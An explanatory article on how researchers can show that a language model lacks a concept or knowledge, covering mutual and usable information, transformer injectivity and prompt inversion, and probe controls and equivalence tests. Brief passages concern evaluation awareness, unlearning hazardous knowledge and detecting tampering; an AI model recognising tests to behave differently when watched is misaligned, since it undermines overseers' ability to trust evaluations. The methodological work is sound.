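# Establishing that a model does not represent something

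## Saying exactly what is absent, and from where

AI developers, auditors and researchers often have to establish that a model lacks something, such as a concept, a trace of a person's race, the know-how to build a weapon, or the recognition that a conversation is a test. This is harder than showing that a model has one of these, which takes a single good demonstration. A search that finds nothing may have been a poor search. Also, "the model does not represent this" has several meanings, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

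Most of these models are language models, neural networks that compute a likely continuation of a text. The software first cuts the text (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer can also carry information from one token's position to a later one through a step called attention. The model uses the last vector in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

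A model's *weights* are the multipliers and offsets inside its layers. Training sets these numbers, which hold what the model has learned and then stay the same whatever the prompt. The model's *activations* are the vectors that the layers produce for a particular prompt, and they hold what the model is computing at that moment.

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from another model's activations. For example, to find out whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, the researcher runs thousands of labelled sentences through the model, records the layer's activations, trains the probe on some of them and tests its predictions on the rest. The most common kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The *probe family* is the set of functions the researcher allows, such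 as all linear functions or all small neural networks.

People claim absence in four main settings. In probing research, a linguist might conclude that a model's early layers do not distinguish subjects from objects because no probe could tell them apart. In fairness work, a bank edits the activations of a model that reads loan applications and wants to show that they no longer reveal the applicants' race, which is a *protected attribute* (a characteristic on which the decision should not depend). In *unlearning*, a developer changes a trained model to remove some knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and must convince an auditor that the knowledge is gone. In safety testing, a laboratory whose model behaved well wants to claim that the model showed no *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it did not recognise that it was being tested.

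### Four claims in one sentence

"The model does not represent X" can stand for any of these:

- *No information*: the activations are statistically independent of X.
- *No access*: no probe in a stated family predicts X better with the activations than without them.
- *No use*: whatever the activations carry about X makes no difference to what the model does.
- *No stored knowledge*: the weights do not hold what the model would need in order to produce X.

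The first three follow distinctions from Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026). *Use and usability* separates internal states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system uses, in both brains and machines. The review concerns states, so stored knowledge is a separate question.

Any of the four can fail while another holds. An encrypted file contains the information in the original text, but a reader without the key cannot access it. The retina's signals carry the identity of the object in view, as Baker and colleagues point out, but not in a form that a linear decoder can read. The brain still recognises the object from those signals, so a linear probe can fail to find a property that the system uses at a later stage.

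Access without use is common too. A rat's brain might carry easily readable detail about the texture of a maze's walls while the rat runs for the cheese and ignores the walls. In language models, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence vectors can encode linguistic properties that the model's main task does not need. (Tests of use need interventions on the activations, which are a different kind of experiment from probing.)

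Stored knowledge can be present without the other three, and they can be present without it. Suppose a model's weights hold the recipe for a nerve agent and the prompt asks for a poem about rain. The activations may have nothing to do with the recipe, but it is still in the weights for the next user. Now suppose another model never learned the recipe, and a user pastes it into the prompt. The activations carry the recipe, a probe might well read it, and the model can copy it out, but the weights hold none of it.

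The claim that activations contain no information about X is the only absence claim that implies others. If the activations at some place are independent of X, no probe can read X there and nothing can use it from there. But a property missing from the last token's vector may be present in the vectors of earlier tokens, and attention in a later layer can copy it from them. An absence claim is too vague to test unless it specifies the layer, the positions and the range of prompts.

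### How much a reader could learn

The standard measure behind the no-information claim is mutual information. Write Z for the property and A for the activations. The entropy of Z is the average surprise at learning its value:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A property that is true of half the prompts has an entropy of one bit. The conditional entropy H(Z | A) is the average surprise that remains for someone who has seen the activations, and mutual information is the difference:

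I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A)

If the activations determine the answer, the mutual information I is one full bit. If they always leave a 90% chance of one answer and 10% of the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and I is 0.53 bits. The no-information claim is that I is exactly zero.

Nobody can compute H(Z | A) directly, because that would take the true probabilities. What a researcher can do is train a probe q and measure its average surprise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed what this buys. A probe's average surprise equals H(Z | A) plus an error term that is never negative, so

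I(Z; A) ≥ H(Z) − (average surprise of the probe)

A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation. A good probe raises that bound and so proves that information is present, but a bad one leaves it near zero, which is compatible with any amount of information. The authors concluded that anyone measuring information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, contrary to the usual advice at the time to keep probes simple.

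Their own experiment shows how far a careful estimate can fall short of the information actually present. They estimated how much information about part of speech, in eleven languages, is contained in vectors from BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural probes and kept the best. On the mild assumption that a word can in principle be recovered from its BERT vector, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's, because the word determines its fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no higher. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Under the same assumption, the 0.13-bit difference cannot be a real loss of information, and they attribute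 such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from finite data.

A measure of access has to build the reader's limits in. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, did this by replacing the ideal reader with the best member of a chosen family V:

Hᵥ(Z) = lowest average of −log f(z) over f in V, without the activations

Hᵥ(Z | A) = lowest average of −log f(z | a) over f in V, with the activations

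Iᵥ(A → Z) = Hᵥ(Z) − Hᵥ(Z | A)

They named this quantity V-information; *usable information* is a plainer name for it. The one condition on V is that its members may ignore the activations, so that seeing more can never hurt. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with errors of a fixed size, it becomes the familiar R² of a regression, scaled by the variance of the target. When it is zero, the property is *guarded* against that family, and the no-access claim is true of that family and says nothing of a larger one. (If Z and A are independent, it is zero for every family, which is why no information implies no access.)

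Limiting the reader also makes the quantity measurable. Xu and colleagues proved that, for many families, the gap between an estimate from N samples and the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, whereas estimators of mutual information perform badly on high-dimensional data. But the constants are large enough that, for a linear family with inputs and targets of length at most one, their bound at N = 10,000 still allows an error of about 0.3 (at 90% confidence) in a quantity that cannot exceed 0.5.

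### Why computation can create access but not information

Mutual information obeys a rule with large consequences for absence claims, the data processing inequality. For any function t,

I(Z; t(A)) ≤ I(Z; A)

Applying a function t to data A never adds information about anything else. Anyone who has A can compute t(A), so they could already learn from A anything they could learn from t(A).

That argument holds only if the reader can compute t, and a limited family may not include such a reader. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA-encrypted messages. To an unlimited reader who knows the public key, the ciphertext and the plain text carry the same information, because one determines the other. But if V is the family of ordinary language-processing functions, the ciphertext contains almost no usable information and the decrypted text contains a lot. Decryption has created usable information,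 so the inequality fails. The same happens to a lesser degree when a network turns a photograph's pixels into features that a linear classifier can use to detect a cat.

Each layer of a language model is such a function t, so a property that no linear probe can find in layer 5 may be linearly decodable in layer 20, even though no new information has entered. A failed probe therefore supports a claim only about the layer where it was run. Extending that claim to later layers would require the data processing inequality, which usable information can violate. Mutual information satisfies the inequality, so a later layer, taken over all positions, cannot contain more of it about the prompt than an earlier layer. Whether a later layer contains less was long an open question, because transformers use many operations that appear to discard information.

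### Different prompts almost never share activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, transformers are injective with probability one, meaning that any two different prompts give different vectors at the last token of the last layer. For practical purposes, then, nothing about the prompt is lost. The theorem covers transformers in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, the usual design for models that generate text. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The components must also be real-analytic, roughly meaning smooth enough that a power series describes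 them around every point, as are the activation functions in all 18 well-known models the researchers checked.

The proof starts from a single pair of prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. Since every component is real-analytic, so is this function, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw hits with probability zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ at the last token, this setting switches off everything except that token's own vector. If they differ earlier, it points one attention head at the first mismatch. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a random draw also has probability zero of hitting any of finitely many such sets, so random initial weights give every prompt a different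 final vector with probability one.

Training might in principle push the weights onto the thin set afterwards. The argument against this is that a gradient step is a real-analytic map and is locally reversible except on another thin set, so it can stretch or bend the cloud of possible weights but cannot flatten it. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to every layer and to other smooth optimisers such as Adam.

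The probability-one claim is about exact real numbers, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. In several models, they compared the last-token vectors of every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors and compared all the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. The nearest neighbours they inspected in Llama and Mistral were mostly Python snippets that differed only in trailing blank lines.

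One of their smaller tests shows the difference between containing information and using it. They put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about the quick brown fox jumping over the lazy something. The next word is "dog" whatever the passage. The final vectors still stayed well apart (by at least 3.5 in Mistral-7B), so they contained information about the passage that wasn't needed for the prediction.

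If different prompts produce different vectors, someone who has the vectors can recover the prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm from the same paper, does this one token at a time. Given the tokens recovered so far, it tries candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the observed vector. It needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer, whereas the theorem concerns only the last vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in 28 seconds on average.

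*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a slower method that searches for each token by continuous optimisation, then picks the nearest real one. On GPT-2, with ten-token prompts from a web corpus, its quickest setting recovered 35% of prompts exactly. More steps and a longer list of candidates raised this to 66.9%, and increasing them further raised it to 97.5%. SIPIT recovered 100% in the same paper's comparison. An auditor who had stopped at the quickest setting might have reported that most prompts were unrecoverable from the activations, even though the failures came from too limited a search.

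The theorem has narrow exceptions. One can build collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The formal argument also doesn't cover ReLU, an older activation function with a kink in it, or several common training practices, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates. Von Strauss notes that no update on an actual computer strictly meets the mathematical condition. The theorem is therefore an idealisation of real models, and conclusions about them depend partly on the collision tests.

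Coarse rounding, or quantisation, is the exception most likely to matter in practice, and its effect depends on what is rounded. Rounding the *weights* just produces a slightly different model. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in their tests after rounding weights to 8 or 4 bits, and SIPIT still recovered every prompt from the 4-bit models. Rounding the *activations* destroys distinctions directly. When von Strauss rounded stored vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits, no prompts collided, but at 4 bits, which leaves about 16 values for each number, 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. If the vectors have d numbers each and the closest pair is a distance m apart, rounding creates no collisions as long as its step is smaller than m/√d. Even at 4 bits, the colliding pairs were few for a pool drawn from 100,000 texts, so rounding is not a reliable way to remove a chosen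 property.

### What is left to claim

If A determines the prompt, it determines everything that the prompt determines. For any property fixed by the prompt, such as its language or whether it mentions a test, H(Z | A) is zero and the activations carry all the information there is. For a property that the prompt only hints at, such as an applicant's race, a slightly weaker statement holds. With S for the prompt,

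I(Z; A) = I(Z; S)

The proof applies the data processing inequality twice, once because the model computes A from S and once because S is recoverable from A. Pimentel and colleagues derived this equality for BERT in 2020 by assuming that no two sentences have the same vectors. They concluded that, on this definition, looking for syntax in a model's vectors is pointless because the answer is known in advance, and urged researchers to study how easily information can be extracted instead. Nikolaou and colleagues similarly warn that when a probe or inversion fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

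A freshly initialised network with random weights is also injective, although it has learned nothing, so the presence of information in the strict sense hardly distinguishes one model from another. Injectivity still matters because it makes the claim "The activations contain no information about race" almost always false if the application contained any. The bank can at most claim that readers of a stated kind cannot extract that information, or that the decision does not depend on it.

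The only sound way to establish the strict claim, that the activations carry no information about a property, is to show that the input carries none. If the prompt is independent of the property, the activations are too, by the data processing inequality. For example, a test prompt that is just as likely to come from a real user gives the model no information it could use to recognise the test. If the prompt has telltale features, the activations will carry them too, and the laboratory must then argue about whether the model extracts and uses them.

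The theorem cannot show whether knowledge is stored in a model's weights, because it holds the weights fixed and varies the prompt. A model whose weights encode how to make a nerve agent and a model whose weights do not will both give different vectors to different questions about nerve agents, so injectivity cannot distinguish them. Mutual information as defined above cannot distinguish them either. A recipe stored in the weights is the same for every prompt, so it has zero entropy and therefore zero mutual information with the activations, however well the model has learned it. Nikolaou and colleagues separate activations from weights when they discuss the Hamburg data protection commissioner, a German regulator who had argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. They say that their result concerns the user's text in the activations and does not resolve the question about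 training data in the weights. A claim of unlearning therefore needs its own definition, usually based on comparison with a model that was never trained on the data.

### Carrying information and representing

Philosophers have long held that carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but does not represent it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a rock and a thermometer both convey information about the temperature, but that it is natural to say only the thermometer has the function of representing it. Information in this sense is always true, whereas a representation can be wrong. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) traces the distinction to the philosopher Fred Dretske and notes that a state can have high mutual information with something in the world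 without functioning as a representation of it.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state of a language model represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink that the printer had in stock. A walker uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. By this standard, a model probably does not represent the Wikipedia passage that precedes "the quick brown fox", though its internal state carries information about the passage.

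Yetman holds that his four conditions are together sufficient for representation but stays neutral on whether each is necessary, so a failed condition is not enough to show that a model does not represent a feature. A rival account by Harding, which he discusses, ties representation to a particular task and adds that the state must be capable of misrepresenting. Yetman rejects the first addition because a map of Toronto should help to explain any journey across the city, and the second because an accurate map leads to failure just as reliably when someone misreads it. On Harding's account, an auditor can show that a model does not represent race when it scores loans, but the finding will not extend to the same model when it writes letters to the applicants.

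## Designing a probe test whose failure means something

When a probe does no better than chance, it may be that no probe of that type can detect the property, or the experiment may have been too weak to find it. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a language model's activations contained information about an option the model had not chosen. The paper fixed its test in advance, checked that the model could do the task, and collected 293 pairs of test cases, enough by its own criteria, but the probe stayed near chance. The paper could report that the probe had failed the planned test, but not why, and it had already used up the held-out data that might have helped in choosing a better method.

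It is best to rule out a weak experiment before running it. The tester first specifies the property and its labels, chooses the layers, token positions and probe family, and decides how small an effect would still matter. The tester then runs the controls and reports the result as an upper bound. Each step guards against a different way of missing a property that the model does represent.

### Labels: the Othello case

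Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal moves. It had eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. The training data were 20 million synthetic games, written only as sequences of squares, without the board or the rules. The model's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

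To find out whether the activations carried the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, and the same probes did only a little worse on a copy of the model with random weights. Small neural networks with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form.

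The linear probes had learned little about colour, even though their error rate was only 20%. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would err about 23.5% of the time.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same trained model using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of black and white. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

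| Probe | Labels | Model | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black / white / empty | untrained | 26.7% (Li and colleagues) |
| Linear | black / white / empty | trained | 20.4% (Li and colleagues), 25.0% (Nanda and colleagues) |
| One hidden layer | black / white / empty | untrained | 25.4% (Li and colleagues) |
| One hidden layer | black / white / empty | trained | 1.7% (Li and colleagues), 1.3% (Nanda and colleagues) |
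| Linear | mine / yours / empty | trained | 0.4% (Nanda and colleagues) |

The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this makes "mine" and "yours" the natural labels. A linear probe failed with the labels "black" and "white" because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the four combinations of m and t are equally common, this product is uncorrelated with either variable, and the linear probe with the lowest average surprise gives both zero weight. The nonlinear probes succeeded because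 a hidden layer can compute the product.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model used the directions they had found. When they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position for that board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

The original negative result was correct for linear probes trained on black/white labels, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no linear probe could read the board. A tester can reduce the risk of this mistake by listing in advance the other ways a model might plausibly represent the property, and labelling the data for each. For example, a model might not represent the difference between "test" and "real use", but might represent whether someone will grade a prompt.

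### Layers and token positions

The choice of layer alone can produce a false negative. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. They trained linear probes to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60 up to layer 4, but about 0.95 by layer 16. Someone who had probed only the early layers could have reported that the model did not represent validity.

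Probing only the last layer can mislead too. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tests whether activations at the end of a prompt predict which of five ingredients a model will leave out of a recipe, after the model was trained to avoid all five. A predictor that knows only how often the model avoids each ingredient is right 77.4% of the time. A linear probe scored 81.6% at layer 24 but 68.4% at the final layer, worse than that simple predictor. When asked which ingredients it would use, the model predicted its own behaviour with 87.8% accuracy, better than any of the probes, so asking the model is a worthwhile check on a failed probe.

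The same applies to token positions. Villuri and colleagues tested two, the last token of the prompt and the token of the answer. A broad claim of absence would require testing every layer and position where the model could plausibly represent the property.

A high or low score at one location is also weak evidence about where the system processes the information. *Decoding the Brain*, a critique of such methods in neuroscience, cites a study that decoded visual motion from brain scans with 86% accuracy in V1, an early visual area, but only 65% in V5, the area specialised for motion.

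### Simple or powerful probes

With enough capacity and data, a probe may also succeed for the wrong reason, by learning the task from activations that merely identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags, so that "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can do well on this *control task* only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

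On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on real tags, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on real ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but word identity was probably easier to read from the first layer, and probes on the second were more selective by 5.4 points.

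Pimentel and colleagues rejected this reasoning. They argued that extracting information and learning the task are the same thing, because a probe can learn to predict a property only if the activations carry information about it. They therefore advised using the best-performing probe. Instead of using a control task, they compared the activations with a baseline representation, such as one without the sentence's context.

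Control tasks also have a practical weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the study, a ranking that contradicted the study's other evidence. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. That number counts both the probe's errors and the effort of learning it, so a probe that has to memorise the labels scores badly without special tuning.

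How strong a probe should be depends on whether the test is meant to show that a property is represented or that it is absent. Success is stronger evidence of representation when the probe is weak, because a weak probe could have worked out little for itself. For showing absence, a strong probe is better, because it could have read the property in many more forms. Someone who claims absence should therefore include the strongest family of probes that the readers in question could plausibly use, and report the results of weaker ones beside it. In the Othello work, for example, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was the clue that something was wrong with the labels.

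Strong probes have costs of their own. They need more training data, and a large network trained on a few hundred examples may fail where a linear probe succeeds. When a strong probe does succeed, it refutes the claim that the property is inaccessible to its family, but not the claim that the model represents nothing of the kind. A developer who has tried to erase a property needs selectivity at that point, to judge whether the probe read the property or reconstructed it. (Linear probes alone are enough when every reader that matters is linear, a case with its own exact theory.)

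### How small an effect would still matter

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the tester must say in advance what size would be too small to matter for the intended use. On balanced data, where guessing gives 50%, a probe with 51% accuracy might do very slightly better than chance on every item. It might also be reliably correct on an identifiable 2% of the items and guess on the rest. If the property is race and the items are loan applications, the first case may be harmless, but the second reveals the race of one applicant in fifty. A tester worried about the second case should set the limit on a measure other than average accuracy, for example the share of applicants whose race a probe can identify with almost no false alarms.

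A test is also much weaker than it looks when the signal appears in only some of the inputs. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical auditor who certifies that a model does not encode gender stereotypes. On sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", a linear probe has an AUC of 1.0. On realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model has an AUC of 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer demographic markers, its AUC is 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample that small.

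Part of that decline is unavoidable. If a share α of the inputs carry the signal and the rest are neutral, their model implies that no probe of any kind can exceed an AUC of

1 − (1 − α)²/2

even when the signal, where present, separates the groups perfectly. At α = 0.3 the ceiling is 0.755. For weak signals, they also derive the smallest share that a test can reliably detect:

α* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

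Here n is the number of test items and s is the distance between the two groups' average activations, in units of the spread within each group. The constants z₁ and z₂ are about 1.64 and 0.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, or *power*. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives 80% as the usual minimum. With s = 1 and 400 items, the test reaches that power only if about a quarter of the inputs carry the signal. If only 5% carry it, the test needs roughly 10,000 items. Hai and Li call a failed probe on less data than that "underpowered", and they would not let an auditor describe the model as "unbiased" because of it.

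### Positive controls and the hidden faces

A positive control is a case where the property is known to be present. A negative result elsewhere is informative only if the test detects the property in the control, and then only to the extent that the two cases are alike. Neuroscientists learned the importance of this similarity from a study of macaque monkeys.

Macaques have several patches of cortex that respond to faces. Dubois (2013), in *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, compared recordings of single neurons in these patches with fMRI scans, which track neural activity through changes in blood flow. The scans came from other macaques looking at the same pictures, which showed four men from five angles each. Linear classifiers on the scans could identify the angle of the face, and they made similar mistakes to classifiers on the neurons, such as confusing left and right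 profiles. But they could not identify the man. In the frontmost patch, 159 neurons were enough to identify him almost perfectly, while classifiers on scans of the same patch did no better than chance. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, published the finding as a warning about negative results from this kind of decoding.

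In one of the patches, the neurons carried information about both angle and identity, but the scans revealed only the angle. The best explanation was how the neurons were arranged; noise was not the main cause. Neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same angle but not the same identity. Each point in the scan averaged over a cubic millimetre, which holds some 20,000 to 30,000 neurons, so the signals about identity largely cancelled out.

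The test passed its positive control by detecting the angle of the face. Its negative result on identity was still wrong, because the brain stored identity in a form that the scanner blurred. Dubois also tried another scanning method, which looks for weaker responses to repeated stimuli. It did not reliably detect identity or angle, so he rightly drew no conclusion about identity from it.

For a language model, the closest positive control is often a copy trained to have the property. In a check for evaluation awareness, for example, it can be a model trained to recognise tests. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tampered with the internal computation of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance. To show that the test could detect correct answers, Ferrara also gave it to a model trained to report such tampering,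 which identified all 100 cases with tampering and all 100 without. In two of the original models, linear probes on the activations detected the tampering with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so information about it was present in those models. The negative result applies only to the yes-or-no answers, however. One model gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence distinguished tampering from no tampering with an AUC of 0.647.

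A trained copy may carry the property far more strongly than the original would. Adding an artificial signal and shrinking it until the test fails is more informative. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used this method after a negative result about numerical descriptors of networks in training. Its test reliably detected an added signal only when the signal was about 7.7 times as strong as what the real descriptors showed, so the paper ruled out only linear signals at least that strong. With probes, a tester can add a small fixed vector to the activations of every positive example and find the shortest vector that the probe still detects. This measures sensitivity only to linear signals, so a scattered or nonlinear signal, like the monkeys' code for identity, needs its own control.

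### Negative controls

A negative control is a case where there is nothing for the probe to find. It catches false successes, and a claim of absence needs this check too, because if a probe passed its positive control by picking up sentence length, its later failure is not evidence that the model doesn't represent the property.

The simplest negative control is a predictor that doesn't use the activations. In Agarwal's recipe study, always guessing the more common outcome across all ingredients was right 65.0% of the time, and every probe beat that. A predictor using each ingredient's rate was right 77.4% of the time. The best probe beat it by only 6.4 points, and the probes at layer 8 did not improve on it.

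A probe trained on shuffled labels can serve as a control if the shuffling leaves possible shortcuts in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by reading the position. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so that the control probes could use this shortcut too. The real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

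An untrained network is a third useful comparison, because random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which linear probes could read two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network once it had about 100 units.

Villuri and colleagues combined several of these controls in a task where a model had to judge whether an ant that followed a list of moves would end at a stated position. They took the false positions from the true endpoints of other paths, and a probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500. A probe of the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.70 on short paths, which showed that the method could work. On long paths it reached 0.58, and they reported that the model had no concealed answer. That reading is reasonable,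 but 0.58 is still above 0.50, and reporting how large an effect the data still allow would be more informative than calling the answer absent.

### Reporting an upper bound

Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent attempts to elicit some behaviour and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. For n attempts with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n. It applies only to attempts of the kind the auditor made.

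Accuracy near 50% is harder to pin down, because guessing is noisy. With n balanced test items, the standard error is 0.5/√n, or 2.5 percentage points for 400 items. The usual 95% margin is about 5 points either way, so 400 items cannot distinguish a useless probe from one that is right 53% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

observed accuracy + 1.645 × 0.5/√n

If the probe scores exactly 50%, the last term must be no more than one point to exclude 51%, which takes about 6,800 items. A useless probe will score above 50% about half the time by luck, and 6,800 items are then too few. For an 80% chance of excluding 51% when the probe's true accuracy is 50%, the tester needs about 15,500 items.

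These figures assume independent items, and ten paraphrases of one prompt are not independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an effect is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, based on 195 measurements that could have detected an effect of 0.335. But the measurements came from only 75 prompts. If measurements from the same prompt were fully redundant, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54, which is too large to support the claim. The researchers acknowledge this problem. Villuri and colleagues avoided it by resampling whole groups of related items when computing their margins of error.

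The bound also applies to the trained probe, which may be worse than the best probe in its family. More training data might help with this, though more test items will not. The test is incomplete if accuracy is still rising as the training set grows.

### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis of no effect, and failing to reject it proves little. With 20 items almost nothing is significant. An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the effect is at least as large as some margin δ, and asks whether the data can reject that:

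H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ against H₁: |Δ| < δ

Here Δ is the difference from chance or from a reference model. The standard test runs two one-sided tests, one against effects of +δ or more and one against effects of −δ or less, and takes the larger of the two p-values. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to apply. At the 5% level, the test succeeds exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −δ and +δ.

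Say the margin is 5 points and a probe scores 52%. With 400 items, the 90% interval runs from 47.9% to 56.1%. The score does not differ significantly from chance, but the equivalence test also fails, so the result is inconclusive. With 4,000 items, the interval runs from 50.7% to 53.3%. The probe is now significantly better than chance, but the equivalence test succeeds because the effect is smaller than the tester said would matter.

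*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the conclusion depends on choosing the margin before seeing the data and having a practical reason for the choice. Anyone can make the test succeed afterwards by widening the margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) set no margins in advance, so it reported the smallest margin that each result would have passed and called it an exclusion bound. When that bound was 0.427 standard deviations, it described the result as inconclusive.

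Ferrara used an equivalence test on 11,216 pairs of trials to bound the models' ability to report tampering at 0.15 percentage points of AUC. That is more precise than the arithmetic above seems to allow, probably because the models usually gave the same answer with and without tampering. Such pairs count as ties and add almost no noise.

### The price of searching many layers

Testing every layer guards against looking in the wrong place, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If the layers were independent, a 32-layer model with no signal anywhere would have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. With 400 test items, its best layer would score about 55% on average.

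The Bonferroni correction, the usual remedy for testing many layers, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each layer must then score about 57.4% to count as a finding, where 54.1% would have been enough for a single test. This is prudent for researchers hoping to discover a signal, but it can make those claiming absence overlook one, because the signal must be stronger to count as they search more layers.

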